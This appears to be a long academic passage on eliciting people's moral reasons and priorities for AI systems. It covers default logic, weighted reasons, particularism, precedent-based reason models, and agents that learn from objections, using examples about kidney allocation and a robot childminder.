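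In the larger study, stability was at least 99% for each of the easy choices and between 86% and 88% for the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time to all six. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer on the controversial choices when they departed from their usual answer (in one case, an average of 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1). Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. People's answers were less stable when the two patients' total scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial choices).

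That pattern fits someone with steady reasons but no settled priority between them. A theory with two proper scenarios would produce the same pattern if one scenario were picked at random each time. Unstable verdicts therefore don't show that the underlying reasons are unstable. Boerstler and colleagues never asked for reasons, but they did find that statistical models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on only about 80% of all possible patient pairs. Models fitted to a simulated person who followed one fixed policy agreed on only 89%, however, so more than half of that disagreement may come from the fitting. The results may still understate instability in the wider population, since 30 of the 82 people recruited for the larger study gave too few answers to be included.

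The interviews by Keswani and colleagues, which reused two of the controversial comparisons, offer some explanation. Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of their judgements, in some cases because they wanted more information about the patients. Such changes can be improvements. Someone who first excludes criminal records and then reconsiders after seeing a real conflict has thought about the question for longer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a related paper on kidney allocation, sorted people by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to those answers. Some people's answers changed because they considered fewer factors over time. This could mean that they had worked out what matters to them or that they were tired, and an interviewer can't tell which from the answers alone. The later answers deserve more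 weight in the first case, and the earlier ones in the second.

### Shared verdicts and different grounds

People can also agree on a moral verdict for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected 500 short moral cases and had three people judge each one. For cases about everyday conduct and about duties, the annotators could also choose from ten principles, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. The annotators agreed on 88% of the verdicts. The researchers measured the overlap between two people's principles by dividing the number both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If one person picks harm and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap was 0.42 for everyday conduct and 0.27 for duties.

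AI models showed a similar gap between verdicts and principles. The three strongest matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. But across all the models in the study, the overlap with people's principles was only 0.35 for everyday conduct and 0.24 for duties, somewhat lower than the overlap between people.

Part of the difference comes from the measures. Two people choosing between two verdicts will often agree by chance, but they will seldom make identical selections when choosing freely from ten principles. When annotators had to pick a single explanation from a short list, they agreed 63% of the time in cases about duties and 73% in cases about justice. Someone who leaves out "respect" also hasn't necessarily rejected it as a reason, since they may have thought that harm covered the case. Even so, the results count against collecting verdicts from many people and recording one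 person's reasons as everyone's. As with Ana's friends, people who give the same verdict can disagree when the facts change.

### Reasons that people endorse

One reply to much of this evidence is that a normative reason doesn't have to be what caused the judgement. Ana may keep quiet from fear of her manager and still sincerely hold that Ben's embarrassment counts against telling the story. Revulsion could produce someone's verdict on Julie and Mark while the risk to a family remains a good reason for it. Machidon and colleagues likewise treat the explanations in their study as grounds that others can inspect and dispute, without assuming that the explanations caused the answers. On this view, an elicited rule only needs to be one the person endorses on reflection.

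This is a reasonable standard for a reason theory, which is meant to justify acts, not explain people's psychology. But researchers then have to measure endorsement, and Hall and colleagues showed that a "yes" followed by a good explanation isn't enough. A stronger test would be to mix a person's own rule with altered versions, such as one with the opposite conclusion or a slightly different premise, and see whether the person could pick out the original. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether the endorsement lasts. Existing studies cover only parts of this. Boerstler and colleagues repeated their questions but didn't ask for reasons, while Keswani and colleagues asked for reasons in a single interview.

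People should also see what their rule implies in cases they may not like. Royzman and colleagues did something close to this with the four students who disapproved of Julie and Mark despite accepting that the act was harmless and that only harm makes breaking a norm wrong. One student withdrew the disapproval, and another gave up the principle about harm. A third explained that he had been reporting society's view, not his own, and the fourth kept both conflicting answers. A survey would have recorded the same inconsistency for all four, but the interviews showed whether and how each would resolve it.

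Reflection might also create the endorsement it is supposed to reveal. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of the reversed opinions would have lasted if they hadn't told participants about the trick. An opinion created that way could pass a test for stability weeks later. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the procedure, such as by having different interviewers start from opposite sides of the question or present the cases in a different order. If people endorse much the same rules under each version, that would be good evidence that the rules reflect their own views.

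## What it means for one reason to take priority over another

A participant who accepts both the queue rule and the dialysis rule needs a priority between them before the theory yields a choice between Cem and Dee. There are several ways to record such a priority, and they differ in what a person can express with them.

### Four ways to represent a priority

Suppose one kidney could go to Eve or to Finn. Eve has young children, and the kidney would probably last longer in her body. Finn will probably die soon without it. A participant thinks Finn's urgency outweighs either of Eve's reasons on its own, but that her children and the longer benefit together outweigh his urgency. Numerical weights capture this view easily. If the children count for 2, the longer benefit for 2 and the urgency for 3, Eve's reasons total 4 and Finn's total 3.

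A fixed order of single rules, the form that Baum and colleagues use for the bridge, can't express this pattern of judgements. The participant's first two judgements rank the urgency rule above each of the other two. When all three facts hold, the urgency rule defeats both of the others, and Finn gets the kidney. Adding ten more weak reasons in Eve's favour wouldn't change the result. The remedy is to add a rule whose premise is the combination ("young children and longer benefit") and rank it above the urgency rule. Eve then gets the kidney. The only proper scenario contains the combination rule alone, because the urgency rule is still triggered and still defeats the two single rules. If ten reasons could favour one patient, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more, so this remedy is practical only when few combinations matter.

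A fixed order also applies in all circumstances. In a 2007 article with the same title as the later book, Horty extends the theory so that default reasoning can establish the priorities too. Dargasz uses Horty's name for the result, a variable priority default theory. Suppose a participant puts urgency above time on the list, except when the urgent patient's transplant will probably fail. Four rules express this, with ⊤ standing for a premise that always holds:

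- δ1: LongestOnList(x) → Give(x)
- δ2: NearDeath(x) → Give(x)
- δ3: ⊤ → δ1 ≺ δ2
- δ4: LikelyToFail → δ2 ≺ δ1

The symbol ≺ means "ranks below", and it can appear in the conclusion of a rule. In a scenario S, δ ranks below δ′ if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ δ ≺ δ′, and the definition of defeat uses that order. The background facts W also include δ3 ≺ δ4 and the fact that ≺ is a strict order. In one example, one patient has waited longest for a kidney and another is near death. If the transplant will probably succeed, the only proper scenario is {δ2, δ3}, and the patient near death gets the kidney. If it will probably fail, δ4 defeats δ3, which reverses the ranking of δ1 and δ2. The only proper scenario is then {δ1, δ4}, and the patient who has waited longest gets the kidney.

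The participant could instead have limited the urgency rule to transplants that will probably succeed, but then a frail patient's urgency would not count at all. Under the variable priority, time on the list overrides that urgency, but the urgency could still override some weaker reason.

Numerical weights combine reasons by addition, but the strengths of reasons don't always add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of an afternoon run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go, but together they are a weaker reason because rain makes the heat more bearable. Adding can also count the same thing twice. "It would cause pain" and "it would cause severe pain" are both reasons not to fire a shot, but their combined strength isn't the sum of the two. Defenders of addition therefore restrict it to fundamental reasons that don't overlap, such as how miserable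 the run would be. In kidney interviews, "six years on the list" and "six years on dialysis" may describe the same hardship, which a form with a separate weight for each would count twice.

An order over sets of reasons doesn't assume that the strengths of individual reasons add up. Suppose a runner finds heat a stronger reason to stay home than wind, but finds rain and wind together a stronger reason than rain and heat together. Adding weights can't reproduce both judgements, because including the weight of rain on both sides can't reverse the comparison between heat and wind. An order over sets can record both. But twenty reasons form 1,048,576 sets, counting the empty one, so people can supply only fragments of such an order.

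| Representation | Two weak reasons beat a strong one | Priority depends on circumstances | Two reasons stay unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of rules | only with an added rule for the combination | only if premises mention the circumstances | yes |
| Variable order of rules | only with an added rule for the combination | yes, through rules about priorities | yes |
| Numerical weights | yes, by addition | only with factors that adjust the weights | no, equal weights are a tie |
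| Order over sets | yes | only with a separate order for each circumstance | yes, if the order is partial |

### What it costs to ask

The quickest way to collect priorities is to ask people to rank a list of reasons, but this produces a complete ranking whether or not they had one in mind. In pairwise comparison, people consider two reasons at a time, ideally in a concrete case, and may be allowed to answer "neither". Researchers can also ask only for verdicts and infer the priorities, either with a statistical model or, as lawyers do, from the reason a court gave for a past ruling.

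Twenty reasons form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If the priorities are total (every pair has a winner) and transitive, an interviewer can skip most pairs, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has in effect ranked A above C. Twenty reasons can be ordered in 20! ways, about 2.43 × 10¹⁸. Each answer divides the remaining orders into two groups and rules one out, and in the worst case the larger group remains. Since 2⁶¹ is only about 2.31 × 10¹⁸, 61 answers can't always single out one order, so any method needs at least 62 questions in the worst case. A sorting method called merge insertion never needs more than 62. A simpler method compares each new reason with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on, and never needs more than 69.

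Incomparability removes this saving. If a person can't rank A against B or B against C, nothing follows about A and C, so the interviewer has to ask. If no two reasons were comparable, the interviewer would have to ask all 190 questions to find that out. A sorting procedure that requires a winner each time would finish in 62 questions but produce an order that the person doesn't have.

The interviewer has to ask more questions when priorities depend on context. If one yes-or-no circumstance can change any of the priorities, the interviewer needs two priority orders, one for each context, which takes up to 124 questions. Ten such circumstances produce 1,024 possible contexts and could require more than 63,000 questions.

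Context can also make the answers inferred for skipped questions wrong. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Frances Kamm, you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You may stand by instead of rescuing the child if the rescue would burn you severely. If the rescue would only make you break your promise, it takes priority over the promise. If priorities were transitive, you could therefore stand by instead of keeping your promise. But that would be wrong, because going to the café wouldn't burn you, so avoiding burns is no reason to stand by instead of going. An interviewer who relied on transitivity would skip the question of whether you may stand by instead of keeping your promise, and record the wrong answer.

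Unstable answers are another reason to ask more than the minimum number of questions. In the repeated kidney surveys, people departed from their usual answer to the controversial choices about 12% to 14% of the time. If all 62 comparisons were as difficult, seven to nine answers would differ from the person's usual view. A minimal set of questions has no repeats to expose these errors, and each wrong answer can also misplace reasons the interviewer never compared directly.

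In practice, many of the 190 pairs don't need an answer, because some reasons always favour the same act and others never arise together. It makes sense to start with the conflicts likely to arise in real cases and leave the rest open until a case requires an answer.

### Estimating weights from verdicts

People who find it hard to compare reasons in the abstract may still be sure what should happen in particular cases. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) try to estimate the weights of reasons from such judgments. Metaheuristics are general search methods for problems with too many possible solutions to check one by one.

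A weighted argument graph represents a situation with nodes for options and considerations, and each consideration has a default weight. Some considerations are reasons, with arrows to the options they count for or against. Others are modifiers, which point to a reason or another modifier and change its weight. An amplifier increases the weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter sets it to zero. Each option's total is the sum of the final weights of the reasons for it, minus the sum of those against it. The options with the highest total are permissible, and if there is only one, it is required.

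In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake, which you can eat or give to your niece. You promised your mother you would eat it (weight 2), and you would enjoy it (2). Your niece is hungry (3) and would enjoy it (2), but she stole a toy today, which counts against rewarding her (3). If your mother releases you from the promise, that undercuts it as a reason, and if your niece regrets the theft, the weight of the theft falls by 2.

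| Further facts | Total for eating | Total for giving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 | eat it |
| release only | 2 | 2 | either |
| regret only | 4 | 4 | either |
| release and regret | 2 | 4 | give it |

Neither fact favours giving the cake away, but together they reverse the verdict. The table combines modifiers in the simplest way, by adding and subtracting them. Alcaraz and colleagues also tested one formula that multiplies them and two that mix the methods.

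The search for weights uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with ten candidate lists of weights. Each weight can range from 0 to 5 and starts at 2.5. Each candidate's score is the number of training cases in which it gives the known verdict. High-scoring candidates are more likely to survive. The program then creates new candidates by joining part of one list to part of another, and changes one weight at random. It repeats this for 100 generations.

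All the data were artificial. The researchers generated a large random graph with weights, drew 500 smaller cases from it, each with five options, and calculated the verdicts. They then discarded the weights, gave the algorithm 200 cases to learn from and kept 300 for testing. The learned weights predicted about 90% of the test verdicts with 50 considerations and well above 80% with 100. Average accuracy stayed above 90% for all four formulas when the researchers replaced the verdicts in up to 40% of the training cases with random ones.

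Much of this success comes from the structure of the graph. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight and skipped the learning, the verdicts were right 62% of the time under the additive formula and 69% to 73% under the other three. The algorithm was given the structure, but in an application people would have to supply it by saying which facts are reasons, which options those reasons favour and what undercuts them. The result on noise also provides little evidence about real mistakes, because random errors have no consistent bias, while a group of people may all overlook the same reason.

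Different weights can fit the same verdicts equally well. If reasons and modifiers simply add, multiplying all the weights by ten changes no verdict. Even differences that do change a verdict can go unnoticed. In the example of Eve and Finn, a fourth reason could be that Finn has waited longer. If its weight is 1.5, Finn wins by 4.5 to 4 when all four reasons are present. If its weight is 0.5, Eve wins by 4 to 3.5. Both weights give the same verdicts in the other 15 combinations of the four reasons, so only cases with all four can show which weight is right.

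Alcaraz and colleagues report how often the learned weights produced the correct verdict, but not how close those weights were to the original ones. One of their experiments suggests that a system can predict verdicts well without recovering how they were reached. When the algorithm combined modifiers by a different formula from the one that had produced the verdicts, it was still right 92% to 96% of the time. They welcome this result because it means the choice of formula matters little, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict verdicts. But the result is more troubling for anyone who wants to read the weights as an account of how much each reason matters, since an incorrect account can lead to nearly the same verdicts. Researchers could check for this by running the search many times and reporting the range of weights that fit, instead of a single list.

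Later work on the approach has been mainly theoretical. In a doctoral thesis, Streit uses the same kind of model to answer philosophical objections to the idea of weighing reasons, and tests a learning agent built on it for accuracy and robustness. At a workshop at the University of Luxembourg in November 2025, Knoks spoke on "weight pluralism" and Streit on reasons and numbers.

Weight pluralism is the view that it takes more than one number to describe a reason's weight. Suppose a child is trapped in a burning building and the rescue would burn you severely. Many people think you may stay out, but that you may also go in, and that going in is better. With a single weight for each side, both acts are permissible only in an exact tie, which any small change in the stakes would break. Pluralists distinguish a reason's power to make an act permissible from its power to make the alternatives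 wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, avoiding the burns has 500 units of the power to permit but only 5 of the power to require, while the child's life has 100 of each. Staying out is permissible because 500 exceeds 100, and going in is permissible because 100 exceeds 5. An interviewer who asks only which reason matters more would miss this difference, so it helps to ask separately whether acting on the other reason would be wrong.

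### Asking which value is wiser

Another way to learn people's priorities is to ask them which of two values is wiser in a given context. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call their version moral graph elicitation. To build a structure that could guide a chatbot, they recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation.

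Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the January 6th rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should attend to. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made or about someone they admired. The interview produced a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when choosing. Participants could edit the card, and 97% ended up with one they were satisfied with.

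The researchers collected priorities by having GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow between the two values for that context. For example, participants judged it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants typically took 15 minutes.

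The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm made for ranking web pages. Each arrow counts as a vote for the wiser value, and votes from highly ranked values count for more. They hoped this would bring out expertise that a simple vote would miss. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant reported having had or considered an abortion, and the value these participants named most often was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more arrows, that value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly when they counted direct votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns only one value in one scenario.

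About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. After seeing one value that others had judged wiser than their own and one judged less wise, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in the graph, which they ignored when ranking the values. But 85 values form 3,570 pairs, so the graph's 100 arrows connect at most 3% of them, even before dividing the comparisons by context. With so few arrows, there are few ways for a cycle to form. PageRank also relies on a kind of transitivity, which Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research.

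The stories are a bigger concern because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a "yes" may partly reflect how persuasive the story is. They acknowledge that the model could bias the results and suggest using real accounts of how people changed their minds. One check would be to give another group a story in which the person moves between the same two values in the opposite direction. If most readers approved of both stories, the arrow would be very weak evidence of which value people consider wiser.

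Even a reliable arrow would mean something different from a priority between reason rules. The researchers define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. This may be because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the other, or because it balances the other against further concerns. By contrast, a reason keeps its force even when a higher-priority reason defeats it. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend in order to save a child still owes the friend an explanation. An elicited theory needs both relations, and an interviewer should find out which one a participant means by saying that one consideration "comes first".

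In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from chatbots to the institutions around them. They object that a preference ordering looks the same whether someone puts career above relationships out of ambition or under social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which would also record how values support one another, for example that someone values honesty because it enables trust. One example they give of such a model is a list of what people attend to, like those on the values cards.

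Recording the ground for a priority would make the priority easier to revise. Suppose someone ranks honesty above tact because honesty enables trust. In a case where no trust is at stake, that ground is missing, and one can ask whether the ranking still holds. Horty's variable priorities can represent this, since the ground can be the premise of a rule about priorities. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

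### Dancy's challenge to stored priorities

Everything so far assumes that a priority someone states today can help to settle a case tomorrow. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's work gives the best-known grounds for doubting this. His starting point is holism about reasons, the view that a fact's contribution depends on the other facts present. Applied to stored priorities, the argument has five steps:

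1. A fact that favours an act in one case may favour it less in another, not count at all, or count against it.
2. A stored rule or priority gives the fact the same role wherever it holds.
3. So for any stored rule or priority, there may be a case that it gets wrong.
4. No finite list can cover all the circumstances that make this difference.
5. So no stock of rules and priorities is safe to apply without judging each new case afresh.

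Dancy supports the first step with examples. A promise is normally a reason to do what you promised, but perhaps not if someone forced you to make it. People's enjoyment of something is normally a reason to help them do it, but if they enjoy humiliating others, their enjoyment is a reason not to help. Someone's need for help is a stronger reason to help if nobody else is around, and a weaker one if the trouble is their own fault.

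A change in the strength of a reason is enough to reverse a priority. Suppose you can save either Christy or both Amelia and Bedelia. Most people would save the two, but if Christy is your child, you may save her instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely endorsed argument for holism is that it best explains such cases. The fact that Christy is your child strengthens the reason to save her. The stored priority "two lives before one" then gives the wrong answer, even though each life still counts in favour of saving that person.

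Horty's reply targets the second step. A default doesn't give a fact the same role everywhere, because other rules in the theory can take the default out of play. For this purpose Horty adds statements of the form Out(δ), meaning that rule δ is excluded, and changes the definition of "triggered" so that an excluded rule is never triggered. The coerced promise then needs two rules:

- δ5: Promised → Keep
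- δ6: Coerced → Out(δ5)

If you promised freely, the only proper scenario is {δ5}, and you ought to keep the promise. If someone coerced you, δ6 excludes δ5, and the only proper scenario is {δ6}. The promise is then no reason at all, as Dancy says, although both rules are general and neither has changed. The enjoyment example needs both an undercutter for the usual rule and a new rule, "if someone would enjoy humiliating others, that counts against helping". Some philosophers who accept holism deny that this is a real reversal, since one could say that only innocent enjoyment was ever a reason.

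Undercutting a reason and outweighing it can give the same verdict in the case under discussion but affect other rules differently. In the earlier lunch example, the director told you to leave the report alone, but the manager's order still defeated your friend's invitation. If the director instead says "take no notice of the manager", the natural translation is an undercutter. The manager's rule is then excluded and defeats nothing, so you ought to accept the invitation.

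Horty's reply shows that holism alone doesn't rule out general rules, because a finite set of them can produce reasons that come and go with the context. Schroeder (2008), in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, likewise treats the conclusion that morality defies generalisation as a further step, which particularists take and invite others to take. As Berker (2007) explains in *Particular Reasons*, particularists hold that one can't state in finite terms when a fact gives rise to a reason or how the reasons in a case combine.

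The fourth step therefore matters most, and the logic can't settle it. Horty shows how to write down an exception once someone has thought of it. If there is always another exception that nobody has thought of, the theory will sometimes give a wrong verdict without any sign of the error.

If any fact could be a reason in some context, particularists have trouble explaining why pain seems a more natural candidate than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some answer that certain facts are reasons by default, unless something special about the context prevents it. McKeever and Ridge, in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that most versions of the distinction between default and other reasons are implausible or don't solve the problem. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, considers the proposal that default reasons depend on what is normal. On that proposal, how widely such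 reasons hold depends on what the world happens to be like, so appealing to them doesn't favour particularism over its rivals.

Väyrynen's point suggests that how safe it is to rely on stored priorities depends on how often exceptions occur where people will use the theory. Researchers could give a participant batches of new cases, derive verdicts from the participant's rules, and count how often the participant rejects a verdict because of a fact the rules don't mention. If that number falls close to zero after a few batches, the priorities are fairly safe for cases of that kind. If it stays high, the particularists are right about that area, at least for practical purposes, and people should use the stored rules only as prompts for their own judgement. Kidney allocation, with its limited set of medical and personal facts, seems more promising than advice about friendships.

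### When neither reason has priority

Some priorities should stay blank even when all the circumstances are fixed, because a person may find that neither reason outweighs the other and that they aren't equally strong either. The philosopher Ruth Chang has done much to clarify such cases.

One standard argument uses a small improvement to show that two claims can be unequal even when neither is stronger. Suppose a participant carefully compares a patient who has three dependents and has spent one year on the waiting list with a patient who has no dependents and has spent seven, and says that neither has the stronger claim. The interviewer then adds two months to the second patient's wait. If the two claims had been equal, the extra two months should make the second claim stronger. Many people would still say that neither is stronger.

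Numerical weights can't represent this answer, because if the two claims have the same total, any addition to one gives it priority. A partial order can represent it by ranking seven years and two months above seven years while leaving both unranked against three dependents.

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such cases. One view is that the two reasons are incomparable, so no positive relation holds between their strengths. Chang argues that they may instead be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides stronger, weaker and equal. Others think that one reason is stronger, or that the comparison is vague, and that people can't tell which way it goes. An interviewer doesn't need to settle this dispute, but the last view is a reason to ask, "Is there anything you could learn about these patients that would help you decide?" People who lack information can usually name what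 they want to know, so if they say that no further fact would help, the case is more likely to be one of parity or incomparability.

When no priority is recorded between two conflicting reasons, a default theory has two proper scenarios, whether the person was never asked, was unsure, or judged the reasons incomparable. The record should therefore include why the priority is missing. Someone who was never asked needs an interview, and someone who is unsure about the facts needs more information. But if someone has considered the conflict and concluded that neither reason wins, asking again until they choose would create a priority they don't hold. Klingefjord and colleagues came across conflicts they couldn't resolve about 4% of the time, and left them out of the graph so that the chatbot could use discretion. A hospital might similarly permit either choice, or draw lots.

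## Building a reason theory one case at a time

A missing priority matters only once a real conflict arises and somebody has to decide it. Common-law courts work on that basis. A judge has no complete ranking of the considerations that might matter, but decides the dispute at hand and gives a reason, and later courts have to respect what the decision implies. In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms in the same way. Canavotto's talk *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023) describes the practice as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances, because each decision adds a little, different people can make the decisions, and they judge situations that have actually come up.

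Horty had already argued in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that judges gradually build a priority ordering on reasons for the whole society. He holds that this describes their work better than the usual picture of judges making and amending rules.

Canavotto and Horty apply the idea to a robot childminder. Parents rarely write down household rules, but they answer their children's requests every day, and a robot could learn from those answers. Thölke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason Model*, reports that they also apply it to choosing who receives a donor organ. As Thölke explains, such a system would collect cases by observing people or by using machine learning to extract them from documents. A separate reasoning program would then work out what those cases imply for a new situation. Automatic collection seems realistic because each case is simple, even if the norms that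 emerge are complicated. The WWTF-funded project similarly aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

### What one decision settles

Suppose the robot looks after Ines and her brother Jon, who often ask to go out before supper. Four factors can favour letting a child go: the child has been indoors all day, a friend is waiting, it is still light, and an older cousin is going along. Three factors can count against it: there is school tomorrow, the child has a cold, and supper is nearly ready.

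One evening Ines asks their mother, Gita, if she can go. Ines has been indoors all day and a friend is waiting, but all three factors against going are present. Gita lets her go "because she's been stuck indoors all day".

Horty's reason model is an account of how such a decision binds later ones. In this model, a case consists of a set of factors F, an outcome s and a rule r. The premise of the rule is a set of factors that are present in the case and favour the outcome. Gita's case is

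F = {Indoors, Friend, School, Cold, Supper}, r = {Indoors} → Go, s = Go.

Let V be a set of factors that favour the winning side, and U a non-empty set of factors that favour the losing side. The case ranks V above U if V contains the premise of the rule (Prem(r) ⊆ V) and every factor in U is present in the case (U ⊆ F).

Two simple inferences justify this. Gita thought being indoors all day outweighed school, the cold and supper together, so it must also outweigh any one or two of them. And if being indoors all day is enough on its own, it is still enough when it is also light outside or a cousin is going along.

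The four factors in favour form eight sets that contain Indoors, because each of the other three can be in the set or not. The three factors against form seven non-empty sets, so the decision fixes 8 × 7 = 56 priorities. The factors in favour form 15 non-empty sets in total, which makes 15 × 7 = 105 possible comparisons. Gita's single remark has therefore settled more than half of them. Asking her about sets of reasons directly would take far longer.

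A case base ranks V above U if any case in it does. A new decision is acceptable if adding it doesn't make the case base rank two sets each above the other. Suppose Jon has been indoors all day and there is school tomorrow. The robot must let him go, because the only reason for refusing is {School}. Refusing would therefore rank {School} above {Indoors}, but Gita's decision already ranks {Indoors} above {School}.

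People who decide later still have some freedom. A week later Jon asks their father, Hugo. Jon has been indoors all day and there is school tomorrow, but a thunderstorm is coming. There was no storm in Gita's case, so Hugo may refuse "because of the storm". Lawyers call this distinguishing the earlier case. Refusing "because there's school tomorrow" would also keep Jon at home, but it would be inconsistent with the case base because it contradicts the priority Gita set.

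In some situations, such as when a friend is waiting and supper is nearly ready, neither parent's decision determines the answer. The robot can then ask one of the parents, and the reply becomes the next case. Parents may contradict each other, and Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* extends the model to case bases that already contain contradictions.

### What the stated reason adds

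An older approach, the result model, stores only the factors and outcome of each case. A past case decides a new one only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. This means the new case must contain every factor that favoured the winner in the past case, and no factor favouring the loser that the past case lacked.

Under this model, Gita's decision covers only 4 × 7 = 28 of the 105 situations with factors on both sides, compared with 56 under the reason model. It applies only when the child has been indoors all day and a friend is waiting, because both factors were present in the case she decided. If all four factors in favour had been present, it would cover only seven situations, while the reason model would still cover 56. Thölke points out that the difference is greatest in one-sided cases. Without a reason, a decision in a very one-sided case guides only cases that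 are at least as one-sided, which nobody was in doubt about.

The extra guidance depends on the stated reason really being sufficient. Thölke illustrates the models with a dog shelter that lets Ursula adopt a dog although her flat is small. She has had a pet before and her income is sufficient, but the shelter gives only her experience with pets as its reason. Suppose the next applicant has also had a pet and lives in a small flat, but can't afford to feed a dog. Under the result model the shelter may refuse, but under the reason model it must approve the application, because the applicant has had a pet and the only factor counted against the application is the small flat, which experience with pets already outweighed in Ursula's case.

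The shelter probably took Ursula's income for granted when it gave its reason. People often mention what was unusual about a case and leave out what they assumed, as Burnay and colleagues found with default assumptions. Whoever records the case should therefore ask, "Would that reason have been enough on its own?" Listing an insufficient income as a factor against adoption also helps the shelter distinguish the new case.

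The model also simplifies by requiring each factor to always favour the same side, which particularists would dispute. The original model allows only two outcomes and, as Thölke notes, doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. Researchers disagree about whether cases should include intermediate factors, such as "not well enough to go out", which either a cold or a sprained ankle could establish. Including these factors shows which step of the reasoning someone rejects, but it makes every case harder to record, and researchers dispute whether it changes what past cases require.

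### Inferring a principle from agreed verdicts

Well before this proposal, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had a program infer a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. Their system MedEthEx, from the mid-2000s, dealt with one type of dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

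For each case, the program received scores from −2 to 2 for how far each option violated or satisfied three duties (to respect autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good), along with the option that the ethicists judged right. It then searched for a principle that fitted all the verdicts, starting with a very general one and adding conditions until it no longer covered any option the ethicists had rejected.

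Four cases were enough to produce the principle that the worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm or severely violate the duty to do good. The principle's verdicts matched the ethicists' consensus in the other 14 of the 18 possible cases.

The method can find a pattern that experts follow but have never put into words. This is useful when people are surer of their verdicts than of their reasons. But assigning the numbers already requires much of the moral judgement, since somebody has to decide that a given refusal is a severe violation of the duty to do good and not a minor one. The method also needs cases on which experts agree, so it doesn't help where they disagree. The resulting principle is a hypothesis about the ethicists' reasons that none of them has asserted, and somebody would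 still have to ask them whether they accept it. Canavotto and Horty avoid this last problem by having people state the reason along with the decision.

### Learning from objections

Baum and colleagues adapt Canavotto and Horty's idea to a software agent that acts first and hears objections afterwards. The agent starts with no rules and no priorities, and repeats these steps:

1. It works out the proper scenarios for the current facts, picks one at random if there are several, and acts on it. Call the chosen scenario S*.
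2. If the advisor has no objection, the theory stays as it is.
3. If the advisor objects, the advisor names the act φ that was due and the fact X that was the reason for it.
4. The agent adds the rule X → φ, unless it already has it.
5. It ranks this rule above every rule in S*.

Three objections are enough to build the whole theory for the bridge.

| Facts | What the agent does | Objection | Change to the theory |
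|---|---|---|---|
| someone is drowning | carries on with its delivery | it should have rescued them, because they were drowning | adds the rescue rule |
| someone is on the bridge | walks on and knocks them in | it should have waited, because they were on the bridge | adds the wait rule |
| both, and the acts exclude each other | picks {wait} and waits | it should have rescued the person in the water, because they were drowning | ranks the rescue rule above the wait rule |

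The first two objections produce no priorities because the agent wasn't acting on any rule at the time, so S* was empty.

Baum and colleagues argue that people can easily act as advisors, since telling someone what they did wrong, and why, comes naturally. It also takes little time, because the advisor never has to describe a general policy. But the agent learns nothing from its correct choices. If it happens to pick {rescue} in the third situation, the advisor doesn't object, and the two rules remain unranked. The agent chooses at random each time, so after five such conflicts there is still a 1 in 32 chance that it has not learned the priority. A court would have recorded the correct decision as a precedent. An advisor could do the same by confirming good decisions and giving reasons for them, though this would take more work.

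### Two messages to a therapy assistant

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, work through the procedure with an imaginary assistant that provides mental health support. It starts with two rules:

- the privacy rule, Sensitive(x) → Protect(x)
- the wish rule, Wish(x) → Follow(x)

The letter x stands for whatever the rule applies to, such as a piece of information or a request. The wish rule has priority over the privacy rule, so a patient can ask the assistant to pass on private information.

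A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive information, so the privacy rule is triggered. He hasn't asked for anything, so the wish rule isn't. The only proper scenario contains the privacy rule, and the assistant, which can't alert anyone without revealing where he is, does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the risk of harm, because the harm was foreseeable. This adds a third rule:

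- the report rule, Foreseeable(x) → Report(x)

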